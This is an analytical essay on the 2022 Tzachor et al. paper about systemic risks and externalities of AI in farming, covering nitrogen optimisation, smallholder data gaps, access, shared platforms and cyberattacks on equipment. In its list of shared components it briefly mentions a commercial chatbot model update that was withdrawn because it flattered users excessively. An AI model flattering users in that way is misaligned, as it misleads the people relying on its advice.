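# The 2022 paper by Tzachor and colleagues on systemic risks and externalities of AI in agriculture

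## The paper, its main terms and its argument

"Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities" is an article on the hazards of using artificial intelligence (AI) in farming. Asaf Tzachor, Medha Devare, Brian King, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published it online in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 23 February 2022 (volume 4, pages 104–109). It is a Perspective, a format for argued opinion. The authors review other people's work, argue from it and report no new data.

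Tzachor, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of civilisation. Devare and King belonged to the Platform for Big Data in Agriculture at CGIAR, a global consortium of agricultural research institutes. These affiliations probably explain why the article covers both cyberattacks on the food supply and the data formats of crop research. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the work. The journal received the manuscript on 20 August 2021 and accepted it on 2 January 2022.

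### What AI does on farms

Most farm AI is machine learning (ML), in which a computer program learns a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. For example, a program trained on thousands of photographs of healthy and blighted leaves can sort new ones without being given a description of blight. The output is often advice, as in decision support systems, which are software that advises farmers on choices such as when to sow, irrigate, fertilise or spray. In precision agriculture, farmers use sensors, positioning and software to vary seed, water and chemicals within a single field, so that poorer and richer parts get different amounts.

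AI has a wide range of uses in agriculture. *Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture* (Sparrow, Howard and Degeling, 2021) lists yield prediction, irrigation control, weed recognition, fruit picking, intensive livestock production, and plant and animal breeding based on genetic data. *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture* (Yuan and Sun, 2026) describes weeding machines in orchards, pest warnings sent to farmers by text message, and machine learning in the mass rearing of insects that eat pests.

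### Systemic risk and externality

The usual definition of systemic risk comes from banking. Kaufman and Scott (2003) defined it as the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just some of its components. They took correlation as the evidence for it, meaning that most or all of the parts move together. *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* explains that parts can fail together either because an extreme event strikes them all at once or because the failure of a few brings down others. Systemic risk is therefore the risk that a failure affects a large part of a system, by spreading or by striking all at once, and does more harm than separate local failures would.

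Farming had a textbook case long before AI. Drought hits neighbouring farms in the same season, which ruins the arithmetic of crop insurance. Suppose an insurer covers n farms, each with losses of variance σ², and the losses of any two farms have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss is then

σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

If the farms are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as the insurer covers more of them. If ρ is above zero, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many farms join. For example, with 10,000 farms and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average loss is about 32 times what it would be if the farms were independent. For the American market, Miranda and Glauber (1997), in *Systemic Risk, Reinsurance, and the Failure of Crop Insurance Markets*, estimated that correlated yields made insurers' portfolios twenty to fifty times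 riskier. Software could correlate losses as weather does. If thousands of farms take their spraying advice from one model, a fault in that model raises ρ.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that the decider does not pay for. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, links externalities to prices that do not reflect the full cost. For example, a farmer spreads more nitrogen than the crop can absorb, rain washes the surplus into a stream, and the village downstream pays to clean its water, a cost that the price of the wheat does not include.

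The drought is a systemic risk but not an externality, because nobody's decision caused it. When one farm fouls a village's stream, the harm is an externality, but it doesn't spread, so it isn't a systemic risk. A risk can also be both, as when many farmers buy the same software. Each purchase slightly raises the chance that a single fault will hit them all, and no buyer pays for that added risk.

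Tzachor and colleagues use both terms in their title without defining them. In the article they write mostly about unintended consequences, and they call everything they discuss "systemic", from data management to the wide use of finished products. The word fits some of these problems only loosely. Poor data would be a systemic risk in the strict sense if tools across a whole region relied on one flawed dataset, but a badly trained program that misleads farmers in one valley is a local failure. Unequal access to technology is widespread and may be unjust, but it concerns who benefits and does not involve a breakdown that spreads from farm to farm.

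Tzachor and colleagues are not alone in using the term broadly. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, do define systemic risks, as risks that evolve from networked interactions in complex systems, but they also include biased algorithms and unequal access. Policy writers often use the term for any danger to a system on which society depends, and all of these risks qualify in that sense. The difference matters when choosing remedies, because a remedy for correlated failure, such as variety among suppliers, does little for a farmer with no internet connection.

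### The argument in steps

The authors do not number their premises, but the case runs roughly like this:

1. New farm technology has raised output, and AI promises to raise it further.
2. Earlier technology also harmed land, water and people.
3. Those harms came from a failure to anticipate and account for its effects. Technology as such was not to blame.
4. AI is likely to repeat the pattern, because developers may again put yield first and large farms will probably again adopt first.
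5. AI in wide use adds dangers of its own, since one error or one attack could reach many farms together.
6. Developers and governments should therefore assess the risks before AI spreads widely.

Premises 4 and 5 rest on three classes of risk. The first concerns data. Research institutes hold large datasets that outsiders cannot find, interpret or reuse, and decades of work have focused on wheat, rice and maize, leaving little data on quinoa, cassava and sorghum. Software trained on this data would give the poorest farmers bad advice, and they would stop trusting it. The second class arises during design and early adoption, when pursuing a narrow goal such as yield can damage ecosystems and small farmers may miss the benefits. The third arises from deployment at scale, when dependence on a few shared platforms makes cyberattacks and cascading failures more likely.

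The first two premises, which are historical, are fairly safe. Tzachor and colleagues cite soil erosion, contaminated water, farm workers' exposure to harmful chemicals and, from a 2010 report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the loss of over 75 per cent of crop genetic diversity. They also grant that mechanisation and larger farms considerably increased labour efficiency, output and profit, while displacing workers and cutting wages.

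The size of the damage is harder to attribute to technology. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2024* (2024) puts the hidden costs of the world's agrifood systems at around 10 per cent of global GDP. Rural 21's summary of the report, *State of Food and Agriculture 2024* (2024), gives the total as about 12 trillion dollars a year and attributes some 70 per cent of it to unhealthy diets, though cheap calories from intensive farming may have shaped those diets. That leaves perhaps 3.6 trillion for everything else, and farm machinery and chemicals account for an unknown share of that. Tzachor and colleagues also don't ask how much forest farmers would have had to clear for the same harvests if yields had stayed low.

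The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also its weakest. If people failed to foresee the harms, then foresight is the cure. But Tzachor and colleagues themselves write that the risks of pollution and lost biodiversity are "broadly known, yet may be difficult to avoid" where yield comes first. That is a problem of incentives, and Sparrow and colleagues argue that private firms have stronger reasons to pursue the benefits of AI than to avoid its risks, because avoiding the risks may mean acting in the collective interest and against private gain. A farmer who knows exactly where the surplus nitrogen goes still does not pay for the damage, because, as Galaz and colleagues note, environmental costs tend to fall outside the accounts of those who cause them.

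One can read the premise more charitably, since Tzachor and colleagues wrote "anticipate and account for", and "account for" might cover harms that people foresaw and ignored. The argument then holds in a weaker form. Risk assessment can help with the dangers in premise 5, which are new and not yet well measured, but it is not enough for the familiar harms in premise 4, because someone must also change who bears them.

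Tzachor and colleagues call the wide use of AI in agriculture both valuable and expected, and they close by warning that risk assessments and responsible research procedures must not stifle innovation in a system so important to human welfare. Their own figures support this warning, since they put the number of food-insecure people at 2 billion, 690 million of them malnourished, and these people would bear part of the harm from delaying useful technology. Sparrow and colleagues count a failure to secure the benefits of AI as a risk in its own right. But Tzachor and colleagues give no rule for weighing caution against innovation. They suggest moratoria for high-risk inventions without saying how much expected harm would justify one, or how long a promising tool should be delayed.

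### Whether anyone had asked before

The University of Cambridge's press release made a bolder claim than the article did. It opens with a hacker disrupting an imagined wheat field run entirely by algorithms, and later quotes Tzachor as saying that "so far no-one seems to have asked" whether rapidly deploying agricultural AI carries any risks. In the article, the authors say only that the consequences are poorly understood and under-appreciated.

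Taken literally, the remark is false. Sparrow and colleagues, two philosophers at Monash University in Australia and a social scientist at the University of Wollongong, had submitted a full survey of the question on 15 June 2021, two months before Tzachor and colleagues submitted their paper. The survey appeared online on 24 February 2022, one day after the Perspective, so Tzachor could hardly have been expected to have read it. The remark is harder to excuse given the paper by Galaz and colleagues, which had been online since 17 September 2021 and was about the systemic risks that might follow from the spread of AI in farming, forestry and fishing. Brian King co-wrote both that paper and the Perspective. The Perspective also cites a 2020 conference paper on cyberattacks against smart farms.

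Two other groups support a milder version of the remark. Galaz and colleagues wrote that few had explored the systemic risks in depth, and Sparrow and colleagues wrote that most discussions had neglected the unintended consequences. Counting Tzachor and colleagues, three groups noted the same gap within about a year, though two of them shared an author.

The Australian survey also covers topics that the Perspective leaves out, beginning with unemployment. Tzachor and colleagues discuss displaced labour as a harm of past mechanisation, but they say little about job losses from AI, mentioning instead that it could relieve people of manual, routine work. Sparrow and colleagues expect large job losses in the long run but small ones in the short run, because robots still coped badly with muddy, cluttered and changeable fields. They add that unskilled field work is hard to automate because it demands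 dexterity in unpredictable places, so AI may remove skilled jobs first and leave a larger share of farm work unskilled. They leave open whether these changes would be bad, since many of the jobs are dangerous or backbreaking.

Other topics in the survey have no real counterpart in the Perspective:

- **Surveillance.** A firm that leases out tractors with soil sensors could sell the readings to a water company, which would then know how badly the farmer needs water and could raise its price.
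- **Responsibility.** If an AI-controlled drone drifts pesticide onto the organic farm next door, the blame might fall on the farmer, the designers or the suppliers of the training data, or on nobody.
- **Food prices.** Share-trading algorithms can interact in unexpected ways, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, and a similar event might distort the price of staples.
- **Attitudes to nature.** Farmers who meet their land and animals mainly as data may come to value them differently.

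Sparrow and colleagues think farm AI mostly promises environmental benefits, through smaller doses of water, fertiliser and pesticide. Their main environmental worry is that it will encourage monoculture through plant genetics. But Tzachor and colleagues treat ecological damage from the pursuit of yield as a central example of AI's risks. Neither group had field measurements to settle the disagreement.

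The literature has since grown considerably. Yuan and Sun, of Guangzhou University, searched two academic databases on 10 January 2026 for papers that combined terms for AI, farming and risk, and found 16,710 after removing duplicates. This count overstates how much has been written about risk, because the search terms included "challenge", a word that appears in almost any engineering paper. Yuan and Sun narrowed the results to 657 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 101 after closer checks. They added 24 papers found through citations or during revision, and analysed all 125.

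Yuan and Sun sort the risks into social, technical and ecological ones. They use "systemic" as broadly as Tzachor and colleagues did in 2022, and include risks such as a sensor corroding in a wet field. A few of the risks are based on measurements, such as an error rate of over 10 per cent in satellite-guided yield monitors. Many are hypothetical, for example that a competitor could tamper with a farm's irrigation instructions or that an app may overlook the diseases of buckwheat. Yuan and Sun argue that the gravest danger is that social, technical and ecological risks reinforce one another. This is closer to systemic risk in the strict sense, but they reach the conclusion by what they call "simple reasoning and deduction". They leave any quantitative assessment to later researchers, along with comparisons of the risks to smallholders and corporate farms, and to rich and poor countries.

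## Costs that fall on ecosystems and small farmers

Tzachor and colleagues fear that developers will repeat an old mistake by designing farm AI only to increase yield. This is an example of narrow optimisation, in which developers tune a model to one measured goal that doesn't account for its other effects.

### The best dose of nitrogen

Suppose a wheat field yields 0.06N − 0.00015N² tonnes per hectare, where N is the nitrogen fertiliser applied in kilograms per hectare. Grain sells for $200 a tonne, and nitrogen costs the farmer $1.20 a kilogram. Each kilogram also does $2.40 of damage to other people by polluting water and air.

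One more kilogram of nitrogen brings in extra grain worth 12 − 0.06N dollars, where N is the number of kilograms already applied. Yield is highest at 200 kg, where that value falls to zero. Profit is highest at 180 kg, where the extra grain is worth the $1.20 that the kilogram costs. If the damage to others is counted too, the extra grain must be worth $3.60, and the best dose is 140 kg.

| Goal | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Grain sales minus nitrogen cost | Cost to others | Net benefit to everyone |
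|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 200 | 6.00 | $960 | $480 | $480 |
| Farmer's profit | 180 | 5.94 | $972 | $432 | $540 |
| Profit minus pollution | 140 | 5.46 | $924 | $336 | $588 |

Cutting nitrogen from 180 kg to 140 kg a hectare costs the farmer $48 and saves others $96, but software built to maximise profit will not recommend it. A more accurate model of the field would only bring the advice closer to 180 kg, because the software's goal would still exclude the costs to others. Someone has to change that goal or the price of nitrogen. With a charge of $2.40 a kilogram on nitrogen, the same software would recommend 140 kg.

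Developers mostly set such goals. According to *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026), learning algorithms for these decisions typically maximise either yield or the economic return on nitrogen. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) argues for maximising profit rather than yield, because fertiliser costs money and has diminishing returns. In *To Measure or Not* (2025), a program learns to fertilise simulated winter wheat. It gains one point for each kilogram of grain and loses two for each kilogram of nitrogen, and it accounts for pollution only through the Dutch legal limit on fertiliser. The worry about yield is therefore slightly out of date, but profit is still a narrow goal.

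In simulations, adding a penalty for nitrate leaching, the washing of nitrogen out of the soil, to a crop-management program's goal reduces the leaching. *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties* (2024) compares three versions of a program that manages simulated maize. Leaching was 0.0009 kg per hectare when the program was penalised only for leaching, 0.21 kg when it was penalised only for emitting nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, and 0.175 kg when it was penalised for both. All three amounts are tiny. *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability* (2024) also reports less leaching when the penalty for it is heavier.

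### Whether farm AI cuts pollution anyway

The best reply to Tzachor and colleagues is that farmers pay for the chemicals they spread, so they have a reason to use less. Companies sell much farm AI on the promise of smaller chemical bills. In the invented field, a farmer who had been applying 200 kg to be safe would gain $12 a hectare by following software that maximizes profit, and other people would gain $48. Real farms have plenty of waste to cut, since crops worldwide take up only about 30 to 40 per cent of the nitrogen that farmers apply.

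The best field evidence is on herbicide use. Camera-guided sprayers use machine learning to recognise weeds and open a nozzle only over them, while broadcast sprayers cover the whole field. *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025) describes a three-year University of Arkansas trial in soybeans, in which a prototype of John Deere's system used 43 to 59 per cent less herbicide than broadcast spraying. Montana State University's *Targeted Herbicide Applications in Montana Fallow Fields* reports savings of 71 to 92 per cent in 2025 trials on fallow land, where the task is easier because there is no crop to tell apart from the weeds. Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* reports that targeted spraying cost less than broadcast spraying in both maize and soybeans at every detection setting.

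Savings can also be small. The seed company Beck's tested two targeted systems in 2025 and found that they still sprayed 90 to 91 per cent of the field, according to *Practical Farm Research* (2025), an account by the dealer Koenig Equipment. The savings probably depend largely on how weedy the field is. Deere emphasises yield instead in its publicity. *Robotics and Automation News* (2025) reports an average gain of two bushels of soybeans an acre from trials that Deere commissioned.

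Spraying less herbicide should reduce the amount that reaches rivers, but few trials measure this. *Precision robotic spot-spraying* (Rahimi Azghadi, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) did, on sugarcane farms in Queensland. Over 25 hectares, the spot-sprayer used 35 per cent less herbicide than broadcast spraying and controlled weeds 97 per cent as well. Irrigation water that ran off the fields three to six days later carried 54 per cent less herbicide. Some of the authors work for the firm that makes the sprayer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

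The Arkansas trial also showed the harm that narrow optimisation can do. At its low-sensitivity setting, the machine sprayed only larger weeds, which saved herbicide and raised yield by about four bushels an acre, probably because the chemical injured fewer soybean plants. But the pigweed that escaped went to seed, and its population rose by 280 per cent a year. The researchers warn that this could speed up herbicide resistance and cost Arkansas growers more than $60 million a year. At the highest setting, weed control was generally comparable to broadcast spraying, and the farmer still saved about $30 an acre over the season. The harm from escaped weeds falls largely on the same farmer in later years, which is a reason to choose a higher setting, but resistant weeds can also spread to neighbouring farms.

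The evidence on nitrogen is less direct because it comes from analyses of fertiliser rates, not from fields where AI set the dose. Bandura, Laboski and colleagues, whose 2025 study Sciworthy summarises, concluded that farmers in the American Midwest who apply roughly the most profitable rate are probably keeping environmental harm low as well, which supports the objection. Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, examined how far farmers could go below the usual advice, given that nobody knows the best rate exactly. Purdue University's *Addressing nitrogen fertilizer uncertainties in corn production* (2026) puts the possible cut at 12 to 16 per cent. Palmero and colleagues estimate that this would reduce leaching by 13 per cent and nitrous oxide by 10 per cent, a benefit worth $230 million to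 $530 million (Purdue's upper figure is $350 million). Deeper cuts would help more but would put yields at a risk farmers would not accept, so Palmero and colleagues call for incentive programmes.

The invented field follows the same pattern. Cutting the dose by 20 kg from its most profitable level costs the farmer only $12 a hectare, but cutting another 20 kg costs a further $36. Better software could plausibly bring about the first cut by making farmers more confident about using less, but it won't bring about the second unless somebody pays for it.

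The most profitable dose of nitrogen fertilizer has also risen in the Midwest, by about 1.2 per cent a year for three decades, according to Roepke (2025), in *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades*. That compounds to over 40 per cent, and software that tracked the optimum would have recommended the whole increase. However, Iowa State University's *Hayes publishes in Nature Communications* (2025) reports the same researchers' finding that moving to the environmentally best rate could cut US maize productivity by 6 per cent while reducing nitrogen losses only slightly. If farmers elsewhere ploughed new land to replace that maize, the overall effect on the environment might be harmful.

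Expansion could also offset the savings from efficiency. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which people use a process more because it has become cheaper. *Agricultural Water Use Efficiency and Rebound Effect*, a study of China, estimates that a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of farm water use lowered actual use by only 0.11 per cent, so about 89 per cent of the expected saving disappeared. The prospects are better where demand is limited by how much people can eat. *Agricultural subsidies and global greenhouse gas emissions* models an innovation that cuts both production costs and emissions per unit of output by 30 per cent. Rebound halves the benefit, but farm emissions still fall by nearly 10 per cent. *On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land* explains why rebound can be greater in a single region than worldwide. A small producing region can sell as much as it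 likes without lowering the world price, so cheaper farming there may lead to more farming. None of these estimates concerns AI, and a sprayer that saves $30 an acre may give farmers much less reason to expand their land than a new irrigation system would.

The measurements on herbicide favour Sparrow and colleagues, who expected farm AI to bring mostly environmental benefits. The warning by Tzachor and colleagues is strongest for nitrogen, because the amount that best serves the farmer's interest still causes damage.

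### From missing data to bad advice

The second way AI could cause harm starts with sparse data on crops such as cassava and sorghum, which can lead to bad advice and then to a loss of trust. Tzachor and colleagues see the same gap in data on mixed systems such as forest farming. They expect food security to suffer eventually, but each step in this sequence needs its own evidence.

Data on small farms are still lacking. *PLANTEUR* (2026) is a test set for programs that identify tropical crops in satellite images, and current models perform worse on it than on an older benchmark called PASTIS. It relies on a French register of farm parcels, which farmers must join only if they take part in the European Union's farm policy. Many small farms don't take part, and the test set leaves out coffee and vanilla because they had too few samples. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut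 Basin of Senegal* (2026) notes that most mapping methods were developed on large, single-crop fields and suit smallholders poorly, especially where several crops share a plot. The review *Sentinel-2 for Crop Yield Estimation* (2026) says a shortage of measured yields is perhaps the biggest obstacle for yield models. Surveys of farmers can be biased, and cutting and weighing crops from sample plots takes a lot of labour.

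Money and effort can close much of this gap. For *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), Cole, Goldberg and colleagues had field teams cut and weigh 1,247 rice samples in Odisha, India, where the plots averaged about a tenth of a hectare. Their satellite model then predicted yields about as well as earlier models had on larger plots. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) warns that its models may not transfer directly to sub-Saharan Africa, but suggests that data from neighbouring countries could reduce the number of local samples needed.

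It is harder to show that thin data leads to bad advice. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models tend to say "apply fertilizer appropriately" when farmers need a dose and a date, such as 120 kg of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. *AgriRegion* (2025) reports that farmers grow sceptical when advice seems generic or impractical. Vague advice is useless but not necessarily harmful. A confident wrong dose would be worse, and farmers might find it harder to spot.

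*Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) reports a randomised trial that casts doubt on how much it matters to tailor advice to individual farmers. The trial covered 257 villages over three seasons, with 2,000 growers of wheat, rice and tomatoes in India and 1,256 growers of maize, sorghum and beans in Kenya. In half the villages, farmers could send photographs of their crops to agronomists, who replied with personal advice. Farmers in the other villages received generic messages. Personal advice did not significantly improve knowledge, yields or income compared with generic messages, and farmers did not find it more relevant. Farmers who read more of the messages did better, whichever kind they received.

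The advisers in that trial were people, and every farmer received some advice, so the trial can't show what bad AI advice would do. But it weakens the assumption that advice poorly suited to their fields is what holds smallholders back. A direct test, registered by Abate (2025) in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, is under way in 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get help installing the chatbot FarmerChat. It runs to March 2027 and will measure knowledge, farming practices, yields and income. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes another Kenyan study, of a chatbot on WhatsApp. The idea that missing data eventually leads to lost trust is still a hypothesis for cassava or forest farming.

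### Who gets the technology

Tzachor and colleagues write that 475 million of the world's roughly 570 million farms are small. They think these farms are particularly likely to miss out on the benefits of AI because of marginalisation and poor internet access. They add that large commercial farms led the adoption of earlier technologies because they had capital to invest and more land on which small gains could add up.

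This is clearly true of machines. Tristen Avent, a doctoral student in Arkansas, calculated that a $25,000 upgrade to a camera-guided sprayer pays for itself after 819 acres, or about 330 hectares. A farmer with two hectares and no neighbours to share with would need over 160 years to recover the cost, and would already have to own a large sprayer.

Advice by phone has spread much faster than in the slow rollout Tzachor and colleagues feared. Farmers in Maharashtra downloaded a government chatbot over 3 million times within months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). It answers by voice or text in local languages. FarmerChat has over 2.1 million users, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), which also announced $60 million to help bring AI forecasts to 100 million smallholders within three years. Some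 farmers don't need a phone. Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter* describes a woman in Malawi who asked about a sick animal through a local agent. The agent read the chatbot's answer aloud in Chichewa, which saved her a 25-mile journey.

These figures measure reach, and a farmer who downloads an app may not use it through a season. They also don't compare small farms with large ones, so the gap between them may have widened even as millions of smallholders came online. Shelton, Gehan and colleagues (2022), in *Critiques of digital tools in agriculture*, point out that averages can also hide exclusion within households, since men often control the phone and the farm's decisions.

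In the largest programme so far, India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the forecasts. Farmers already know whether the rains have come, so a useful forecast has to improve on that knowledge. For an area around 18 degrees north that is still dry on 26 June, historical dates alone give a 9 per cent chance that the rains will start in the next week, but a calculation that allows for their absence so far gives 42 per cent.

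At longer lead times the AI weather models alone did not meet this standard, and one of them was overconfident. Aitken and colleagues therefore blended two AI models with the updated historical odds, and the blend outperformed those odds up to four weeks ahead. It also predicted an unusual pause in that year's monsoon. Farmers who trusted the raw AI output might have been worse informed than before. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the blend depended on over a century of Indian rainfall records. A country with poorer records would have less to blend. Tzachor and colleagues had described this data problem, and in this case it was checked for beforehand. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that India's weather service has since launched its own AI monsoon model.

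Sending the messages cost less than half a cent per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), so even a small benefit would repay the cost. Earlier trials suggest that farmers do benefit. Fiona Burlig and colleagues, in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, ran a randomised trial in 250 Indian villages and found that farmers whose forecast was worse than they expected planted less land and spent less on some inputs. Cole and colleagues tested a free phone service that gave 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha advice from agronomists, without a chatbot. Harvests rose by about 4 per cent. In areas short of rain, severe crop loss became 21 per cent less likely, but the service did not help farmers hit by sudden river floods. Two of the four researchers work for the non-profit that developed the service, and a third sits on its board.

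It is not yet known whether the AI forecasts themselves raised harvests. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* registers an experiment from the 2025 season, but no results have been posted. The experiment compares farmers who got phone calls and texts with farmers who got only texts, so it is better suited to measuring the effect of the calls than the effect of the forecast.

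### Being left out and being harmed

Smallholders without access to AI are not necessarily worse off than before, and any harm comes through the market. Demand for food responds weakly to price, so when large farms use new technology to grow more, the price falls by a larger percentage than output rises. Suppose that AI raises the supply of maize by 2 per cent and that a 1 per cent fall in price raises consumption by half a per cent. The price must then drop by about 4 per cent, and a farmer who sells the same harvest as last year earns about 4 per cent less. But many smallholders buy more food than they sell, and they gain from cheaper maize. The lower price therefore hurts some poor farmers and helps others, and Tzachor and colleagues do not separate the two groups.

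Lock-in is a danger only for farmers who get the technology. Tzachor and colleagues warn that smallholders may become tied to proprietary systems they do not fully understand. Shelton and colleagues give examples: farmers using a "free" tool may have to buy a particular brand of fertiliser at a fixed price, or may lose advice and credit if they depart from its list of practices. Shelton and colleagues are summarising criticisms and don't measure how common such terms are. Public services like those in Maharashtra and Odisha have no sales motive, at least while governments and donors keep funding them. Wider access is the obvious remedy for exclusion, but it would expose more farmers to lock-in wherever the cheapest adviser is a company with products to sell.

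Over 98 million children work in farming, fishing, forestry and livestock, and Tzachor and colleagues also argue that software that doesn't account for who does the work "might sustain their exploitation". They give no example of this happening, and leaving children out of a model does not by itself put any child to work. Narrow optimisation could be the mechanism. If software maximises a household's cash profit, it treats unpaid family labour as free, just as it treats pollution as free in the nitrogen example, so a plan with more hand-weeding can look better than one with a hired worker. Ceballos and colleagues saw a hint of such a shift with their human advisers, whose personalised advice slightly raised family labour and lowered hired labour. Machines that do the weeding would instead reduce family labour. Researchers running trials of farm chatbots could settle the matter at little expense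 by asking who in the household did the extra work.

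## Shared technology, cyberattacks and cascading failures

Tzachor and colleagues think the danger grows when many farms run on the same software. They expect commercial farmers to rely on "a small number of easily accessible ML platforms", which would become central points of failure. They discuss three different mechanisms without distinguishing them. An attacker may disable or corrupt a component that many farms share. A model may, without any attack, make the same error on every farm that uses it. In a cascading failure, one system may fail and bring down others that depend on it.

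An attack or a repeated error can hit farms that have no dealings with one another if they use the same product. Failures can also cascade between businesses that depend on each other, even if they share no product. For example, when a slaughterhouse closes, nearby cattle farmers cannot sell their animals.

### A thousand farms

Suppose 1,000 farms each have a 1 per cent chance of a software failure in any season. The table compares three ways of supplying their software, assuming that suppliers fail independently and that a supplier's failure stops all its customers.

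| Who supplies the software | Average failures per season | Chance that more than 30 farms fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different supplier for each farm | 10 | Under 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| Ten suppliers with 100 farms each | 10 | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| One supplier | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The average is the same in every row. With one supplier, 99 seasons in 100 pass without any trouble, which can make the arrangement look safer than it is. That supplier is a single point of failure, a component that many users depend on and whose failure stops or corrupts them all. Splitting the farms among ten suppliers makes moderate trouble more common but disaster much rarer, with only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of losing 300 or more farms in a season. But if all ten suppliers rent the same cloud service, farmers may unknowingly face the same risk as in the bottom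 row.

A large supplier may also be more reliable than small ones because it can afford better engineers. If its chance of failure were 0.1 per cent, the average number of farms affected would fall to one a season. The case against it would then be that 1,000 failures at once probably do much more harm than 1,000 spread over many years, because neighbours and repair firms can help ten farms in a week but not a thousand.

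### What farms actually share

Tzachor and colleagues name TensorFlow and PyTorch as the common platforms, but both are poor examples. They are free software libraries, first released by Google and Facebook, that provide ready-made code for building and training models. Developers download a copy and run it themselves. A sprayer whose makers trained its weed detector with PyTorch doesn't need to connect to the library's website, so it would keep working if the site disappeared.

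The main way that systems sharing software could fail together is through a bad update, but updates spread unevenly because developers install new versions at different times. In December 2022, the experimental version of the PyTorch library contained a malicious file for about five days, but the stable version was unaffected. A flaw that had gone unnoticed in the library for years would be more worrying, since most copies in use would contain it.

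Other components fit the description better, because a single fault in them can reach many farms at the same moment:

- **A machine maker's update channel.** Manufacturers can send new software to connected tractors remotely. The best-known failure of this kind happened outside farming, in July 2024, when the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Nothing on that scale seems to have happened to tractors.
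- **A cloud service.** In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted a large number of websites and apps for much of a day. A farm that gets its irrigation schedule from the cloud could lose it in such an outage, while a machine with its model on board would carry on.
- **A widely used model.** In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days because it flattered users excessively. A farm chatbot built on a commercial model can inherit such faults. Likewise, if India's agriculture ministry had sent out an overconfident model's raw monsoon forecasts, every recipient could have received the same bad odds.
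- **Satellite positioning.** In May 2024 a severe solar storm disturbed positioning signals while farmers in the American Midwest were planting maize. Many whose tractors steer by satellite had to stop and wait, though the signals soon recovered.

Only the solar storm is known to have interrupted work on many farms together, and it involved neither AI nor an attacker.

### Wrong doses and flash crashes

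Tzachor and colleagues illustrate a repeated error with a monoculture where the same algorithms manage irrigation, fertiliser and inspection everywhere. They suggest that a model error or badly calibrated sensors could lead to too much fertiliser, damaged soil microbes and large-scale crop failure. A shared model would repeat its error on every farm, but a badly calibrated sensor would affect only one farm unless the factory miscalibrated the whole batch. Too much fertiliser is also unlikely to make a crop fail within a season. In the invented wheat field, adding 40 kg of nitrogen beyond the dose that gives the highest yield lowers the harvest by only 4 per cent, though it adds to the pollution.

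Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment*, modelled a hypothetical 100-acre maize field in Nebraska where an attacker had altered the fertiliser doses, leaving some areas with too little. In their three scenarios, the harvest fell by 10 to 25 per cent and the farmer lost about $13,000 to $32,000, or 12 to 29 per cent of what the field would have earned after fertiliser costs. The study assumes that the attack succeeds and doesn't estimate how likely that is. It also prices maize at $7.53 a bushel, and a lower price would shrink the losses.

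Freyhof and colleagues add that many farmers may use the same equipment, which could put a whole area or country at risk. By a rough calculation from their figures, if the worst scenario struck one such field on each of 1,000 farms, the farmers would lose about $32 million and 4.3 million bushels in total. American farmers grew 13.7 billion bushels in 2022, so the lost grain would be about 0.03 per cent of the national harvest. To cut that harvest by 1 per cent, the attack would have to reach about 3.2 million acres. An attack could therefore seriously harm many farmers in one district without a noticeable effect on shoppers. Yuan and Sun later list tampering as a risk too, but add no evidence of how likely it is.

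Tzachor and colleagues also warn of "flash crashes", in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can step in. In one such crash, on 6 May 2010, a leading index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent during the day and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Fertiliser spreaders on neighbouring farms don't respond to one another, and a crop takes days or weeks to show the effect of a wrong dose. Software that trades grain or reorders stock for shops can react to other programs too quickly for anyone to intervene, so the comparison suits markets and logistics much better than fields.

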